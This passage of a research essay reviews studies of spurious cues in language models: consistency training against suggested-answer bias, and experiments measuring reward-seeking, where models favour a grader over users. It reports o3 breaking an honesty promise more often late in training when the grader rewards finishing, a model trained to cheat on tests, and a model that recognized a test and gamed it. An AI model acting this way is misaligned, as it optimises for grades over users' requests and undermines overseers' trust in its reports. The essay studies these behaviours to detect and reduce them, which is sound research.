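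These results are dated, since RoBERTa is tiny by current standards. Joshi and He found some sign that better pretraining makes edits less useful. On MultiNLI, the older model BERT did slightly better with edited data than with unedited data (60.2% against 59.7%), but RoBERTa did worse (70.0% against 73.8%).

The linear result may not apply directly to reward models. Like the earlier comparisons of equally long replies, a pair that differs only in accuracy does little to change the weight on length or on core features other than accuracy, such as clarity. Editing one core feature in preference data should therefore do less harm to the others, but it also does less to remove unnamed cues.

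### Training a model to disregard a suggested answer

The best evidence for transfer comes from edits to a cue. Language models often change their answer when a user suggests a wrong one, then write reasoning that supports it without mentioning the suggestion. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained GPT-3.5 not to do this:

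1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with no suggestion in the prompt.
2. A program adds a suggestion that a randomly chosen option is correct.
3. The model trains to give its original answer and reasoning in response to the altered prompt.

The method trains the model only to give the same answer with and without the suggestion. No person judges the answers, and the original answer doesn't need to be correct. The suggestion is random and so sometimes right, which means training rewards ignoring it rather than doing the opposite. A tie similarly avoids the overcorrection that reversed comparisons can cause.

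Chua's team trained the model on 10,000 of these examples and 10,000 ordinary instructions. They tested it on new tasks, with the trained cue and eight others. As a control, they trained another copy on its own answers to prompts without suggestions, to see how much any further training would help.

For most cues, the table shows how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the cue pointed to it. For "Are you sure?" and the order of the replies, it shows how often the model changed its answer.

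| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (the trained cue) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Earlier example in the prompt has a wrong label | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact mentions one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Black square marks one option | 52% | 34% | 21% |
| Good bet turns out badly, or the reverse | 34% | 33% | 25% |
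| Model must explain a wrong answer already in the chat | 33% | 32% | 25% |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two replies to compare | 51% | 48% | 49% |

Biased answers fell by 86% for the trained cue and by an average of 37% for the other eight. Further training in general explains some of that 37%, because the control's average fell by 12%. On the other eight cues, the trained model gave about 28% fewer biased answers than the control.

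Varied wording was important for this transfer. GPT-4 wrote 64 versions of the suggestion, and the team added a negated form and put the suggestion in different parts of the prompt. When they trained with only one version, bias on the other cues fell by 20%, not much more than in the control.

The order of the replies was the clear exception. When asked which of two replies was better, the model changed its answer in about half of the cases if the replies switched places, with or without the training. Chua and colleagues suggest that the training didn't help because there was no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. Their method also can't target this cue directly, because it needs a version of the prompt without the cue, and two replies always have some order.

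The training also did not make the model more consistent when the question itself was reworded. The team rewrote each question in ten ways and measured how widely the answers varied. The variation was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits after either consistency training or the control. GPT-4's answers varied by 0.76 bits, so there was room to improve.

The experiment shows that feedback about one cue can carry over to others. But GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and newer models may treat hints quite differently, so the 37% shouldn't be used to predict how current models will behave.

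### One shared mechanism or a general invariance

The feedback may have carried over to some cues and not others because only some feed into the same internal signal as the labelled cue. Suppose a model has a signal for "something in the prompt points to option B", and each unit of the signal adds 2 to the score for option B. A user's suggestion raises the signal by 1, which adds 2 to the score, and a black square raises it by 0.6, which adds 1.2.

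Training on suggestions can reduce the signal's effect on the score, say from 2 to 0.3 per unit. The square then adds only 0.18 to the score instead of 1.2, even though no training example contained a square. Alternatively, training can stop the suggestion from raising the signal, which leaves the square's effect at 1.2.

If the suggestion always has the same wording, the model can easily learn to block that wording. If it comes in dozens of wordings and places, reducing the signal's effect may be easier than blocking each version separately. This would explain why varied wording helped, and why the training did not change the model's sensitivity to the order of the replies or the wording of questions, neither of which points to an answer as a hint does. The background and watermark in a photograph may also influence a classifier through separate features, so that correcting for one does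 not correct for the other.

The explanation doesn't fit every result in the table. An argument for a wrong answer is also a hint, yet consistency training reduced its effect by only 11%. Chua and colleagues think the model may copy the argument's faulty steps, which would be a different way of reaching the same wrong answer. They found no obvious pattern in how much the training reduced each cue's effect.

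Another result suggests the model may have become less deferential rather than better at recognizing what is irrelevant. On tasks that required it to repeat a user's mistakes, where the user's text was the core feature, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%.

A direct test would choose the held-out cues in advance and divide them into two groups. The first would contain new kinds of hint, such as an answer key with an error or a remark about what most people chose. The second would contain cues that don't recommend an answer, such as the order of the options, the formatting or the wording of the question. Training on suggested answers should reduce bias from both groups if it teaches the model to ignore spurious cues in general, but only from the first if it acts on a signal that the hints share. Chua's results for reply order and question wording already favour the shared signal, but the comparison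 is rough because those two tests used different measures from the rest.

Researchers should also include useful hints, to check whether a model has learned to tell relevant information from irrelevant or merely to discount hints. Either model would discount a fun fact about the letter L, but one that discounts hints in general would also make less use of a fact that bears on the question, and so do worse when the hint was good.

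They could also look inside the model. Before any training, they could measure how a suggested answer changes its internal activity, block that change, and record how much each of the other biases shrinks. If consistency training later most reduces the same biases that shrank most here, a shared signal is the likely cause.

The same design would work for reward models. A developer could train on pairs of replies that differ only in an opening compliment and are labelled as ties, then measure whether the model still rewards agreement with the user's opinion (a related cue) and bold text (an unrelated one).

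### The grader's approval as a cue

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs. The grader may be a reward model, a program that runs tests on code, or a person. Its approval is a cue present in all graded data, and it predicts the reward perfectly because it is the reward. A model could therefore learn to do the task well, or learn to work out what the grader will score highly and produce that. Researchers call the second tendency reward-seeking.

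The two usually lead to the same output. To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model had learned about its grader while keeping the task the same. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model writes thousands of documents about a fictional world, such as news articles and internal memos. In half of them, the grader rewards one coding style, such as double quotation marks. In the other half, a different authority, such as users, prefers single quotation marks.
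2. One copy of the model trains on these documents. A second copy trains on a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Both copies do the same coding tasks, and a program counts how often each uses double quotation marks.

If R is the rate of double quotation marks, the measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta=\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader: double, users: single})-\operatorname{logit}R(\text{grader: single, users: double})$$

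where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader over the users. This is close to the test for invariance in the definition at the start, except that what changes is the model's information about its grader and not the prompt.

The documents need to cover a second authority because a model might reasonably infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. The method failed to identify whose preferences a model followed when the documents covered only one authority. With two, it correctly identified them for three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which the team had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively.

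The team then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run for capabilities, with no safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised to be honest but could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The documents stated either that the grader rewarded finishing while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing.

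| Stage of training | Breaks promise, grader rewards finishing | Breaks promise, grader rewards honesty | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what the documents stated about the grader. In the tests of coding style, the average preference for the grader's side also grew during training, by amounts that varied between tests. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less. Training that rewarded gpt-oss-120b for cheating on tests raised its average shift toward the grader's side from 33 to 86 percentage points.

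Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment in which the effect did not appear. It used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo and o3 differ in many ways, so the two results don't show which part of o3's training mattered.

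### Why broader training may not help

The usual remedy for a spurious cue is to add examples in which it misleads. Adding photos of waterbirds on land works because the label still depends on the bird. New graded tasks can't make the grader's approval misleading, because the grader sets the reward for those tasks too. Pleasing the grader earns the same reward as doing the task well when the grader judges correctly, and more when it makes a mistake. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that expanding the range of training tasks may fail.

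An equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes the argument more precise. Borrowing from population genetics, the report describes how the log-odds L of a behaviour change during reinforcement learning:

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, κη is a constant for the training recipe, and g is how far the behaviour's reward exceeds that of the alternatives, in standard deviations. If attempts to please the grader and attempts to do the task get the same reward, g is zero and their proportions stay the same however long training lasts. If pleasing the grader gets even slightly more reward, it becomes more common, although slowly at first. At the same g, the log-odds of the behaviour rise only about 4% as fast when 1% of attempts show it as when half do.

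More varied training tasks could even favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simplified mathematical model, compares reward-seeking with habits that work in only one kind of task. A trick for passing one set of coding tests is reinforced only by those tests, while thinking about the grader can be reinforced by every task in the training set. As the number of different tasks grows, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

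This conclusion depends on the assumptions that thinking about the grader improves the reward on average and that this skill transfers between tasks at least as well as the alternatives. The post describes several of the model's other assumptions as unrealistic. Readers also pointed out that arithmetic and abstract reasoning transfer well without being reward-seeking. The same is presumably true of trying to do what the user asked. So varied training should weaken narrow tricks, but it doesn't determine which general strategy replaces them.

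A behaviour can also spread without being rewarded. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Only an answer's quality affects its reward, but better answers are more likely to have a certain trait. As training makes good answers more common, the trait becomes more common too. If careful attempts at a task tend to mention the grader, such mentions could increase for this reason alone. Counting them would then overstate how much training rewards attention to the grader.

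Developers need to know which of these pressures is making a trait more common, because the remedies differ. If a trait spreads only because it accompanies good answers, good answers without it would weaken the link. If the grader mistakenly rewards the trait directly, the developer has to fix the grader. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a quantitative framework for describing the training pressures that make a trait more common.

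### Data that could separate the two

The most obvious useful examples are cases where the grader is wrong and someone finds out. In one of Højmark's examples, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt revealed that the grader rewarded even ones. A version of o3 gave an even number. A person comparing the two possible answers could mark the odd number as better, which would reward following the request over satisfying that grader.

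However, the model is now graded on that person's verdict. A model could learn from many such comparisons to please the most careful judge, but it would still exploit any error that judge misses. The sycophantic replies that people sometimes preferred to correct ones are examples of such errors. Better judges miss fewer errors, but comparisons can't penalize a fault that no judge notices.

Developers could also make the grader hard to predict. Suppose a sound solution passes 90% of the time with any grader, while a solution tailored to one grader passes 98% of the time with that grader and 60% with any other. The tailored solution passes more often only if the model guesses the grader correctly more than about 79% of the time. The prompt must therefore contain no clue about which grader will be used, and the graders must not share the same blind spot. Training would then favour sound solutions,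 but developers still couldn't tell whether the model produces them for the user's sake or because they are the safest way to get a good grade.

Edited pairs could address that question more directly by varying what the model has learned about the grader while keeping the requested output the same. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt probably isn't enough. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that recognized such a prompt as a test and sided with users because it expected graders to reward that. Their documents avoid this problem by changing what the model has learned before it sees the task.

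The method was designed for measurement. If it were used for training, a model might learn that the real grader rewards ignoring what the documents state about graders, and so pass the test while still seeking reward. A developer who trained with it should hold out some authorities and behaviours for testing. For example, after training a model on pairs about quotation marks, the developer could test whether it keeps a promise when new documents state that the grader would prefer it to break the promise.
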